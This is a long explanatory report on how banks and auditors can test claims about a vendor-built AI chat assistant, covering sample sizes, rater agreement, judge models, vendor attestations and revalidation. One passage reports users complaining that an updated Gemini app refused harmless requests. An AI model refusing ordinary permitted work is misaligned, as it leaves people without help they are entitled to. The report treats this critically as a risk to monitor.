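A person usually has time to question a model's estimate before acting on it, but an agent may already have moved the money. American Banker's article also describes networks of agents in which errors spread because one agent's output is the next one's input. In SR 11-7, the agencies told banks in 2011 to evaluate how a model's results affect other models that use them and to consider aggregate risk, but they did not describe how to do so for systems that choose their own next step. The article's argument that SR 11-7 was about individual models and does not fit such networks is therefore only partly true.

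The article also reports that Galileo AI, which sells AI evaluation tools, found that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. The figure illustrates how errors can spread, but without details of the experiment, it is little help in estimating how often this would happen in a bank.

The critics seem right about the techniques, and the defenders about the principles. A bank that wants to reuse SR 11-7 for its chat assistant can keep the inventory, the independent validators, the analysis of overrides and the post-launch checks almost as they are. Because it cannot inspect the reasons for the model's design, it will have to replace most of the work on conceptual soundness with more testing of how the assistant behaves. The warning about single tests matters more than it did in 2011, because the review of conceptual soundness, another main source of evidence,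 now provides much less of it.

Validation probably cannot be the main proof that an agent is safe. If a bank's assistant can refund fees, even a very good test record leaves some chance that a customer will persuade it to give a large, improper refund. If a separate system blocks any refund above a $50 limit that the assistant cannot change, the bank can bound the loss on each refund without knowing how the model reasons. The auditor can test the limit in an afternoon by asking for a $51 refund. The auditor should then check whether the assistant will give the same customer $50 twenty times.

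## Stating a safety claim that a sample can test

An auditor can test a $50 refund limit with a single request because a fixed program enforces it. No program enforces the accuracy of everything a language model writes, so evidence about its answers has to come from a sample. A sample can only test a claim that specifies what would count against it, so it can't test the claim that "the assistant is safe."

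All figures for the bank's chat assistant from here on are invented. The assistant runs on a vendor's model and handles 200,000 conversations a month. Its managers claim that it gives wrong and harmful advice about accounts in at most 1 conversation in 1,000. Even if they are right, up to 200 conversations a month could include such advice, and the board should see that number before it accepts the claim.

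### The parts of a testable claim

The claim has to define the harm precisely enough that two reviewers reading the same conversation would usually agree on whether it occurred. For the assistant, harmful wrong advice could mean a statement about an account that contradicts the bank's terms on that day and would cost a customer money if they relied on it. A wrong branch opening time would not count.

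The bank must also decide what to count, since one conversation may contain ten replies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from a document the AI developer Anthropic published about its model Claude 2. Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 test prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers therefore cannot work out how often a single response was harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

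The population is all the uses that the claim covers, such as all conversations with retail customers in September. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a booklet for its bank examiners, tells them to define the population first and then pick items from it at random. Examiners who pick items by judgement, for instance by looking for angry customers, may find real problems but cannot estimate how common they are. Test questions that the product team wrote have a similar weakness, because they don't come from real use. As Kaur points out, a clean result on test questions puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use unless somebody can show that the questions are like real use.

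Testing an agent with simulated customers is faster than testing it with real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the digital bank Nubank can run 100 simulated conversations with a customer-service agent in less than ten minutes. The simulation uses imitations of any tools that would change an account, so it cannot show how the real systems would respond. Nubank uses it to screen out bad versions of the agent, but still bases deployment decisions on results with real customers.

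The tolerable rate is the highest failure rate at which the auditor would still accept the claim, here 1 in 1,000. It cannot be zero, because only a check of the whole population could rule out every failure. The confidence level limits the chance that an assistant passes when it fails more often than the tolerable rate. At 95%, that chance is at most 5%. Passing does not make the claim 95% likely to be true, because that probability also depends on what else the auditor knows about the assistant. The OCC forbids its examiners to change either number once they have selected the items, since they could otherwise choose a standard that the sample meets.

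The last part is an expiry condition, which states when the evidence stops counting. Under the OCC's booklet, results hold only for the period sampled. Some evidence suggests that this caution suits language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during the life of one model than it changed between that model and the next. Changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions may explain part of the variation, but a bank changes its assistant's instructions too.

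With all six parts, the managers' claim might read: "Based on a random sample from September, we are 95% confident that the assistant gives wrong account advice that would cost the customer money in no more than 1 in 1,000 conversations with retail customers. This claim expires after six months, or earlier if the vendor changes the model or the bank changes the assistant's instructions, tools or fees."

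### How many conversations to read

Suppose the true rate of harmful conversations is *p*. A conversation picked at random is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent conversations are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants this to be no more than 5% when *p* equals the tolerable rate, so that an assistant at or above that rate would rarely produce a clean sample. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

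*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and the auditor rounds *n* up. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*p*.

| Tolerable rate | Harmful conversations a month at that rate | Conversations to read, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 29,956 |
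| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 299,572 |

The OCC's table for examiners includes the first two sample sizes but stops at 1%, and examiners who need a lower rate have to ask the agency's economists. The formula does not use the population's size, so 2,995 conversations would be enough whether the assistant handled 200,000 a month or 20 million. One person would need about 150 hours to read them at three minutes each.

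The calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every harmful reply. If they catch only 80% of them, the bank needs 3,744 clean conversations to support the same claim. An auditor can estimate the catch rate by slipping conversations with known harmful replies into the set they review.

Solving the same formula for the failure rate gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*, after *n* conversations without a failure. A sample of 100 conversations with no failures therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 3%.

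### The usual sample of 25

Auditors commonly test 25 instances of a control that operates often, such as a second signature on payments. The OCC's formula yields 25 for a tolerable failure rate of 9% and a confidence level of 90%. If none of the 25 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 11% at 95% confidence. With the same result, the bank's assistant could still have more than 22,000 harmful conversations a month.

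The sample size comes from habit, not a rule. Under an early version of the paragraph on control tests in *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard, external auditors were to set the sample size by judgement after weighing the tolerable rate, the likely rate and the risk they would accept of trusting a control too much.

A sample of 25 items is sensible for many controls. A payment without a second signature is usually still correct, and the auditor has other evidence about how the control works. By contrast, each failure in the assistant's sample means a customer could lose money. An auditor could still use 25 items to check whether staff followed up the assistant's alerts, as long as nobody cites the result as evidence about the assistant's answers.

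### Good systems that fail the test

The zero-failure test can reject acceptable systems. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half of what the bank tolerates. The chance that 2,995 conversations contain no failure is 0.9995^2,995, or 22%, so the test would reject this acceptable assistant 78% of the time.

The bank can reduce this error by reading more conversations and allowing some failures. In each row below, a bad system has the same 5% chance of passing.

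| Failures allowed | Conversations to read | Chance that a system at half the tolerable rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% |

The bank has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose the validators plan to read 2,995 conversations, find one failure, read 1,747 more without another, and report that they met the standard for one allowed failure. This gives the assistant two chances to pass, which raises the chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6% for a system exactly at the tolerable rate. The OCC requires a new sample when examiners want to test more items than they first planned. If the validators don't draw a new sample, they can still report an upper bound for the original one, which is about 0.16% with one failure in 2,995 conversations.

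A failed test also needs careful wording in the audit report. After one failure in 2,995, the auditor can report that the bank's evidence does not support the claim, but not that the assistant breaches the tolerable rate.

### Near-duplicate tests

The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but test sets often contain many versions of the same question. A product team might write 300 templates, such as "What does it cost to send money to [country]?", and fill in ten countries for each. All ten answers may depend on whether the assistant understands the fee for foreign transfers, so the other nine versions reveal little beyond the first.

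Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* is the correlation between them. The correlation is 0 if the variants fail independently and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 3,000 tests then give about as much information as 3,000 / 5.5 = 545 independent ones, and the upper bound after a run with no failures rises from 0.1% to 0.55%.

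Kaur warns that this correction is only a first approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between templates. For these figures, that model gives an upper bound of about 0.34%. The two methods give different corrections, but under either one the bank's 3,000 tests do not support a claim of 1 in 1,000.

The correlation is hard to know because a run without failures doesn't show whether failures come in groups. The bank has to take the figure from an earlier run or assume a cautious one. An auditor who finds neither in the file can use the worst case, in which each of the 300 templates counts as one test and the bound is 1%. The bank could avoid the problem by writing more templates with fewer variants, or by sampling real conversations. Real conversations can also cluster, for instance when a fee change prompts thousands of customers to ask the same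 thing.

### Severity

A failure rate, like the count of exceptions in the Basel test, counts small and large losses equally. If the assistant has 200 harmful conversations in a month, and 198 of them cost the customer $30 each while the other two cost $40,000 each, those two account for 93% of the total loss.

The bank should therefore make separate claims for harms of different severity, much as it puts systems into risk tiers. It might accept a rate of 1 in 1,000 for advice that costs a customer less than $100, and 1 in 100,000 for advice that could cost someone their savings. The OCC likewise tells examiners to lower the tolerable rate and raise the confidence level as the potential impact grows.

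Kaur bases the strictness of the test on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the bank thinks that launching an unsafe assistant would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the assistant is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. A clean sample then justifies the launch only if it is at least 100 times as probable with a safe assistant as with an unsafe one. If "unsafe" means a rate of 1 in 1,000 and "safe" means half that, the bank needs 9,204 clean conversations. A clean sample of 2,995 is only about 4.5 times as probable with the safe assistant (22% against 5%).

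### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

Supporting the stricter claim, 1 in 100,000, takes more clean conversations than the assistant has in a month. Engineers faced a much more extreme version of this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they began their work because some safety-critical systems were required to fail less than once in a billion hours.

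Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods could not establish such rates. By the rule above, a billion-hour claim needs about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. They also examined two apparent shortcuts. The first was to extrapolate from the improvement seen as engineers fix faults, but this also needed too much testing. The second was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Proving independence at such low rates would also take an impossible amount of testing.

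Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by examining what a clean record predicts. If an evaluator knows little else about a system, a period without failure gives only about an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. For the bank, 2,995 clean conversations would give roughly even odds that the next 2,995 are clean, and only about a 1.5% chance of a whole month without a failure. Greater confidence requires other good evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works, and that kind of evidence is scarce for a language model.

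One way around the limit is to prove part of the claim without sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines testing with mathematical proofs that most inputs cannot make a program fail, so sampling only has to cover the rest. Nobody can yet do this for the text of a large language model, but a bank can do something similar with the controls around the model. Suppose a separate program makes the assistant's payment tool available in only 1% of conversations, so that a wrong payment cannot happen in the other 99%. To show that wrong payments happen in at most 1 in 100,000 of all conversations, the bank has to show a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 within that 1%. That takes 2,995 clean conversations in which the tool was available, instead of 299,572 drawn from all conversations, provided the auditor has checked that the program blocks the tool in the other 99%.

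### Estimating rare failures from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also tried to estimate rare failures of language models without waiting for them to occur. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that got a safe answer once may still have a small chance, *q*, of getting a harmful one. They measured *q* for 100 to 1,000 queries and converted each value to a score, −ln(−ln *q*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, suggests that the top scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict the worst query among as many as 90,000.

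The forecasting method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Its forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, but attackers have a strong reason to use different ones. Forecasts this rough can help a bank decide where to test more, but they cannot confirm a claim of 1 in 1,000.

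In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal workings so that it gave harmful answers more often, then reduced each answer's weight in proportion to how much more likely the alteration had made it. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, which a bank using a vendor's closed model does not have. The researchers also found that an innocent rewording of a query could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is weak evidence about the others that customers will use.

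Another approach, used in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), changes the questions instead of the model. It concentrates tests on the kinds of question that a model tends to get wrong, then adjusts the estimated error rate to correct for this. It estimates error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. This precision applies to a defined set of questions, so a bank would still have to show that its customers ask similar ones.

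Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, developed a method that works on closed models. It estimates the probability of a rare response in stages. If 1 prompt in 10 leads to a fairly bad response, 1 in 10 of those to a worse one, and 1 in 10 of those to a severe one, the severe response has a probability of 1 in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they studied only excessively long and repetitive output. Their prompts came from a mathematical procedure rather than from users, and they caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often a failure will happen in use.

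For a bank, the most practical method may be the one that Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often they would occur after release, then compared the forecast with the actual rate. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher, mainly because the test setup differed from the real service. In 9 of 20 categories, the method was also less accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

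A bank could replay its own customers' conversations in this way whenever its vendor offers a new version, without access to the model's internals. It would still have to read enough of the new replies to meet the sample sizes above, and it would be unlikely to find very rare harms. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million conversations, which is five months of the bank's traffic.

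## Validating a language model the bank did not build

Replaying old conversations is one of several tests that validators can run on a model they cannot look inside. The vendor of the bank's assistant does not disclose the model's weights (the numerical settings it learned) or most details of its training data. The bank sends text to the vendor's computers and gets text back. SR 11-7 expected banks to validate the models they bought as well as those they built, and to get evidence from vendors about how the bought models were designed.

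### What banks report doing

Many banks skipped validation for their first generative AI tools. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that most banks classified Microsoft's office assistant Copilot as a productivity tool, so their model validation rules did not apply. Risk.net surveyed 13 banks for *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026). According to the site's *Risk Management* page, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The other 11, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided whether to validate them based on the level of risk.

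ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, surveyed model-risk staff shortly before SR 26-2 came out, but does not state how many responded. In the survey, 59% said their institutions listed AI systems in a separate inventory from other models, up from 14% a year earlier. Of all respondents, 42% said they never validated the systems in a separate AI inventory, and 38% did so only sometimes. When institutions classed an AI system as a model, 87% validated it at least sometimes. The choice of inventory therefore seems to strongly affect whether anyone tests a system, and an auditor should find out who made that choice for the assistant.

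Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025) covered 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. Of the large banks that used AI, 43% (about a dozen) had validated uses of generative AI, compared with 13% of medium-sized banks. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports that 18% of the European banks it surveyed had validation standards for generative AI, and 4% had dedicated tools. All of these figures are self-reported, and "validated" could mean anything from months of independent testing to a short review.

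In ProSight's survey, the most common check on AI was human review, which 71% of respondents used, while 10% tested how often the AI made things up. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* adds that only one bank in five used tools to measure whether such review worked. Even effective human review cannot support the claim about the chat assistant, because its managers want it to answer without staff reading each reply.

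The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that nobody can validate a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model like the one behind Copilot. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model-risk leader at Citi, wants banks to classify both the generative AI system and each application built on it as models, and to validate them before use. Sharma bases this on tests whose results are confidential, so outsiders can't weigh them. But Sharma also concedes that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, so the two disagree less than it seems. The bank only has to show that its own assistant answers questions about its own accounts, not that the vendor's model works for everything.

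### Conceptual soundness without the weights

Validators can first ask whether the task suits a language model. Explaining why a customer paid an overdraft fee requires flexible language, but the amount of the fee is in a table. A validator might approve the model on condition that an ordinary program inserts the amount.

They can then examine what the bank built around the model. The consultancy iason (2026) notes that a system's behaviour depends heavily on its prompts (the written instructions it receives), the index of documents it searches and the logic that connects its parts. The bank's validators can inspect all of these even without access to the model's weights.

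Many bank assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in the bank's documents and the model writes an answer from them. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for validating these systems, developed partly by staff at Wells Fargo. The method separately measures whether the passages are relevant, whether the answer sticks to them, whether it is complete and whether it addresses the question.

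Measuring the search and the model's answers separately helps validators find the cause of an error. Suppose the assistant quotes last year's transfer fee. If the search returned last year's fee schedule, the bank has to clean up its documents. If the search returned the current schedule, the model misread it, and validators can confirm this by giving the model the right passage directly.

Validators should next check whether the bank has acted on the model's known limits. For example, if the vendor warns that the model makes mistakes in arithmetic, and customers ask how much interest they will pay, validators should look for a control that passes the calculation to a conventional program. If a limit is documented but nobody has acted on it, an auditor can easily raise that as a finding.

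Validators can also run the same questions through alternatives, such as another vendor's model or the search box already on the bank's website. If the search box does as well, the bank is taking on new risk for little benefit. These tests don't explain why the model writes a particular sentence. Explainability was the top challenge in validating AI for ProSight's respondents, named by 67%. The rest of the validators' evidence has to come from testing.

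### A test set from the bank's own use

Sudjianto and colleagues built test questions from the documents that a system searches. Their method converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar documents into topics and samples from every topic. A language model then writes questions from the sampled documents. Some questions have a simple factual answer, and others require several documents or some reasoning.

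Sampling by topic covers subjects that a random sample would mostly miss. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting. A random sample of 500 conversations would contain two or three of them. If a bank tests rare topics more heavily, it must weight the results by each topic's share of real traffic. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 4% of mortgage questions, which make up 2% of traffic, and on 0.5% of the rest. The overall error rate is about 0.57%, but a simple average of the two rates would give 2.25%.

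One weakness of questions written from documents is that the documents always contain the answer. Real customers also ask about things the bank never wrote down, and they leave out which account they have. In these cases, the right reply may be a question or a referral to staff. An election test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good used more realistic wording. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) explains that the researchers took popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact phrasing.

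A bank can take real test questions from its own logs if it keeps them. Many banks do not, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. Roughly half of the banks in that study kept logs mainly for audits and investigations, and those logs would be enough to build a test set.

People who know the products then have to label the replies. At least two should label the same replies without seeing each other's answers, and neither should work for the product team. Simple agreement can look impressive when failures are rare, so statisticians use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

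κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which the labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had used each label just as often but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two experts each mark 10 of 200 replies as harmful, but only 5 replies are marked by both. They agree on 190 replies, or 95%. By chance they would agree on 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.47. The bank's failure rate would be 2.5% if it counted only the replies both experts marked, and 7.5% if it counted every reply that either expert marked. Before going further, the bank should have the experts discuss the ten disputed replies, tighten the definition of harm and label a new batch.

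### Grading by another model

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so many developers use a second language model to grade the first. Banks have been more careful. *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, part of Risk.net's 2026 study of 44 banks, reports that almost a third had automated some of their generative AI testing, but few let a model's grades count toward a sign-off without a person involved.

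Sudjianto and colleagues objected to model judges because a judge may share the misconceptions of the model it grades, and because nobody can fully explain its verdicts. They preferred measures that compare the meaning of an answer with the source text, which are easier to explain but can miss the point of a sentence. *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) warns that one such measure, BERTScore, may rate two software tests as very similar even when their steps follow a different logic. It could also rate "free on weekdays" and "free except on weekdays" as very similar. Sudjianto and colleagues also used models trained to detect contradictions, which should catch some of these cases.

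The worry about shared misconceptions is reasonable, and using a second model as the judge does not always remove it. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes an automated check that an application must pass before release. Two people labelled responses without knowing the judge's verdicts, which is good practice. But the independent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from the same Google model family as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was used in the evaluation runs. A bank would do better with a judge from a different developer.

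Validators have to compare whichever judge the bank chooses with human raters. A bank could mostly copy the protocol in *ProactBench* (2026). *ProactBench* had people rate 60 items from five models as fail, partial or pass, then compared their ratings with those of its judge, GPT-5.4. It chose the statistics before collecting the ratings and tabulated which verdicts the judge and the people disagreed on. Its raters were graduates recruited online, but a bank would need people who know its overdraft terms.

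An LLM judge that agrees well with humans on one question may agree less on another. *Gravity Well Echo Chamber Modeling With An LLM-Based Confirmation Bias Model* (2025) used the same judge to score online comments on two criteria, and its weighted kappa against a human was 0.57 on one and 0.35 on the other. The samples had only 40 and 20 items, so some of the difference may be chance, but a bank should still check its judge separately for accuracy, privacy and tone.

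A judge's errors also distort the failure rate, and for rare failures the distortion can be enormous. Let *p* be the true rate of harmful conversations, *s* the share of them that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports a rate of

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose the assistant's rate of harmful conversations is exactly the tolerable 1 in 1,000, and the judge catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of 200,000 conversations, it flags 160 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so the reported rate is 1.08%, about eleven times the true rate. A lenient judge that caught half the harmful conversations and flagged no harmless ones would report half the true rate. *Dr-CiK* (2026) describes judges chosen to be stricter than people in doubtful cases. Erring on the strict side is safer for a safety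 claim, but it makes the raw figure almost useless as an estimate.

The bank can solve the equation for the true failure rate, *p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), but the answer depends too much on the false-alarm rate, *f*. If validators think *f* is 0.9% when it is really 1%, they will calculate a failure rate of 0.23% instead of 0.10%. If they label 300 harmless replies and find no false alarms, they can conclude only that *f* is probably below 1%.

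Sudjianto and colleagues calibrated their automated scores in two stages. They first used human labels to convert each score into the probability that a person would approve the answer. They then applied conformal prediction, which gives each answer a set of possible labels that should include the human's label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set contains both "acceptable" and "harmful", a person should decide. But the 90% is an average over all answers. If only 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful, a method could reach 90% while omitting "harmful" from the set for every harmful answer.

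For rare harms, a judge is more useful for choosing which conversations people read. Suppose the assistant's true rate is 1 in 2,000, so 100 of September's 200,000 conversations are harmful. The same judge catches 80 of them and raises 1,999 false alarms. Staff read all 2,079 flagged conversations and confirm the 80. The claim allows 200 harmful conversations in total, so the bank must still show that the judge missed no more than 120 among the other 197,921. It can do this if staff read a random sample of 4,940 of those and find none that are harmful, which has about a 61% chance of happening.

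That makes about 7,000 conversations to read. Without the judge, the bank had to read about 10,510 to give the same assistant a 57% chance of passing. The method relies on staff recognising a harmful reply when they read one, but nobody needs to know how accurate the judge is, because a poor judge leaves more failures for staff to find in the random sample.

### Rewording, repeated runs and new versions

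Because a language model's answers vary, Informa Connect, a conference organiser, advises validators to look at the spread of answers over many runs, and McKinsey recommends testing both repeatability and sensitivity to wording. Neither gives figures for how many banks follow this advice.

A validation report that gives only average accuracy doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in a few questions or spread across all of them. Repeated runs can show this. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time over 100 questions with ten runs each. It may get the same five questions wrong on every run, perhaps because a document is missing, which the bank can fix. Or it may get every question wrong about once in twenty runs, in which case there is no single gap to fill, and a customer who gets a wrong answer and asks again will probably get a different one.

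Validators can test whether wording affects a model's answers by writing each question in several ways and counting how many questions it answers correctly in every version. They should count results separately for questions with spelling mistakes, questions with missing details and questions in other languages. In Gardner's election test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

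When the vendor releases a new version, the bank should compare its answers with the old version's question by question, because a real decline could pass for noise in the total scores. Suppose the old version answers 480 of 500 questions correctly and the new one 469, a drop of about two percentage points. If 15 answers became wrong and only 4 became right, chance alone would produce a split at least that bad only about 1% of the time. Validators can also use the 15 new errors to locate the problem. If 12 of them concern foreign transfers, the bank could keep the assistant off that subject until it has found the cause.

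### What vendor documents attest

Vendors usually answer requests for evidence with documents. Four kinds are common, and each supports a different claim.

| Document | Whose statement it is | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The vendor | How a named version did in the vendor's own tests, and its known limits | How it does with the bank's prompts, documents and customers |
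| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The vendor has a management system for AI that meets the standard | How often any model is wrong |
| SOC 2 report | An independent accountant | The vendor has suitable controls over security and sometimes related matters; a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period | Whether answers are correct |
| Contractual test rights | Both parties | The bank may test the model or demand information | Whether anyone has done so |

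A system card is the only one of the four that describes a model's behaviour. The vendor chose the tests, so an auditor should give more weight to the weaknesses the vendor admits than to the strengths it reports. The auditor also needs to check that the card covers the version the bank uses.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews with which an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that an outside body examined these arrangements, and it is some evidence that the vendor has a process for handling problems a bank reports. But the standard sets no maximum error rate, so a vendor could carry out every required review and still sell a model that often misreads fee schedules. The certificate may also cover only part of the vendor's business, so the auditor should read its scope.

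A SOC 2 report is more useful for assessing the risk that one customer's details reach another, because security is always in scope. Some reports also cover "processing integrity", which includes whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Even then, the accountant tests the vendor's controls and does not normally assess the assistant's answers. SOC 2 reports often list controls that the customer must operate, such as removing access when an employee leaves, and an auditor can check whether the bank operates them.

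*The Model Has Changed*, a paper by Boyadjiev, Pleune and Kong from the consultancy Protiviti, advises banks to negotiate contracts that subject vendor models to validation and give the bank enough documentation to understand them. The Risk Management Association's *Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) cautioned that such terms do not guarantee that vendors will comply, though they give the two sides something to discuss. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a review by Singapore's financial supervisor, covers how banks handle AI in practice. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary, lists testing, contingency plans and updated legal agreements among the practices for third-party AI.

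Banks have had little success in getting more information from vendors. Only 2% of ProSight's respondents said vendors do very well or extremely well at describing the hidden parts of their models. Almost half said that 10% or fewer of their model vendors provide evidence of independent validation, but 96% had not ended any vendor relationship over such failings in three years. These figures cover vendors of all kinds of models, and a bank probably has even less bargaining power with a large AI developer. Because the bank is unlikely to leave a vendor that refuses to provide information, the auditor should ask what it does instead.

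### The tested system and the deployed one

A report of test results should identify exactly which system produced them, because error rates can differ between systems. In the October sample that Gardner describes, 13.9% of chatbot answers to questions about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

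Gardner's announcement lists the seven products but not the method the researchers used to access them. They could have typed the questions into the public websites or sent them through developer interfaces, which other companies' software uses to reach the models. The difference could matter because a vendor may run some safeguards, such as a web search for current facts, only in its own app. To measure the effect, someone would have to ask the same questions both ways in the same week and compare the error rates.

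Anthropic had run its own election test earlier in the year, using over 200 prompts in three wordings each. Two of its models started a web search 92% and 95% of the time, and Anthropic concluded that users were consistently routed to up-to-date information. But the test measured whether a search began, and a model can search the web and still give the wrong deadline. Both tests could therefore be accurate, even though they give readers opposite impressions.

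A bank that builds its own assistant normally uses the vendor's developer interface, so it can't assume that safeguards in the vendor's consumer app will protect its customers. A validator who tries questions in the consumer app is also testing a different system from the bank's.

The validation report should therefore record everything that could change an answer:

- the exact model version and its settings
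- the bank's instructions to the model
- the documents in the search index, with their date
- the tools the assistant can use
- any filters, whether the bank's or the vendor's

An auditor can compare this record with the live system on a given day. If the bank tested the assistant with a filter that engineers later switched off because it slowed replies, the test results don't describe the assistant that customers use. The auditor can also ask the live assistant twenty of the test questions through the bank's website, to catch differences that the record leaves out.

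### Updates and revalidation

Vendors sometimes change a model without telling customers much. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes an August update to Google's Gemini app whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users then complained that the app refused harmless requests, including a question about converting a document, and its average rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. The website campaigns against AI, and complaints don't measure how often the app refused harmless requests. Still, if a bank's validators weren't checking for a change like this, its customers would notice it first.

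Developer interfaces often let a bank stay on a fixed version of a model, which greatly reduces this risk. The vendor may still change the filters around the model, and it will eventually retire the version. A bank can watch for silent changes by asking the same 200 questions every night. If the assistant normally gets 2% of them wrong, chance alone would produce ten or more errors on fewer than 1% of nights, so ten errors is a sensible alarm threshold. Validators can use the nightly test to detect when the evidence for a claim of 1 in 1,000 may no longer hold, but the test is far too small to support that claim itself.

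McKinsey describes banks moving from periodic validation to validation triggered by changes, at least for less risky models. This can work only if the bank finds out about the changes. The triggers and tests below would be reasonable for the chat assistant.

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The vendor's model version | The full test set, question by question against the old version, and a replay of recent conversations |
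| The bank's instructions or filters | The full test set |
| Fees or other documents | Every question whose answer changed, and whether the search still finds the old document |
| The assistant's tools or permissions | The risk rating first, then the new use, before customers get it |
| The judge model | Its agreement with the stored human labels |
| Nothing known, but the nightly alarm went off or complaints rose | A sample of recent conversations, read by people |

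The row for the judge is easy to forget. If the vendor updates the judge, the assistant's failure rate may appear to fall only because the grading has become more lenient.

A bank also has to decide in advance what it will do if the new version fails. In ProSight's survey, 40% of respondents said their institutions would pause a model after a sufficiently severe result. Pausing is harder when the vendor is about to withdraw the old version, because the bank can't rely on going back to it. The bank would need enough staff to answer customers in the meantime, or a reduced assistant that handles only the topics the new version passed on.

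## What a benchmark score proves

The bank's own set of test questions is a benchmark, and so are the public tests behind many of the scores in a vendor's system card. An auditor can ask the same questions about both benchmarks.

### How developers build and score a benchmark

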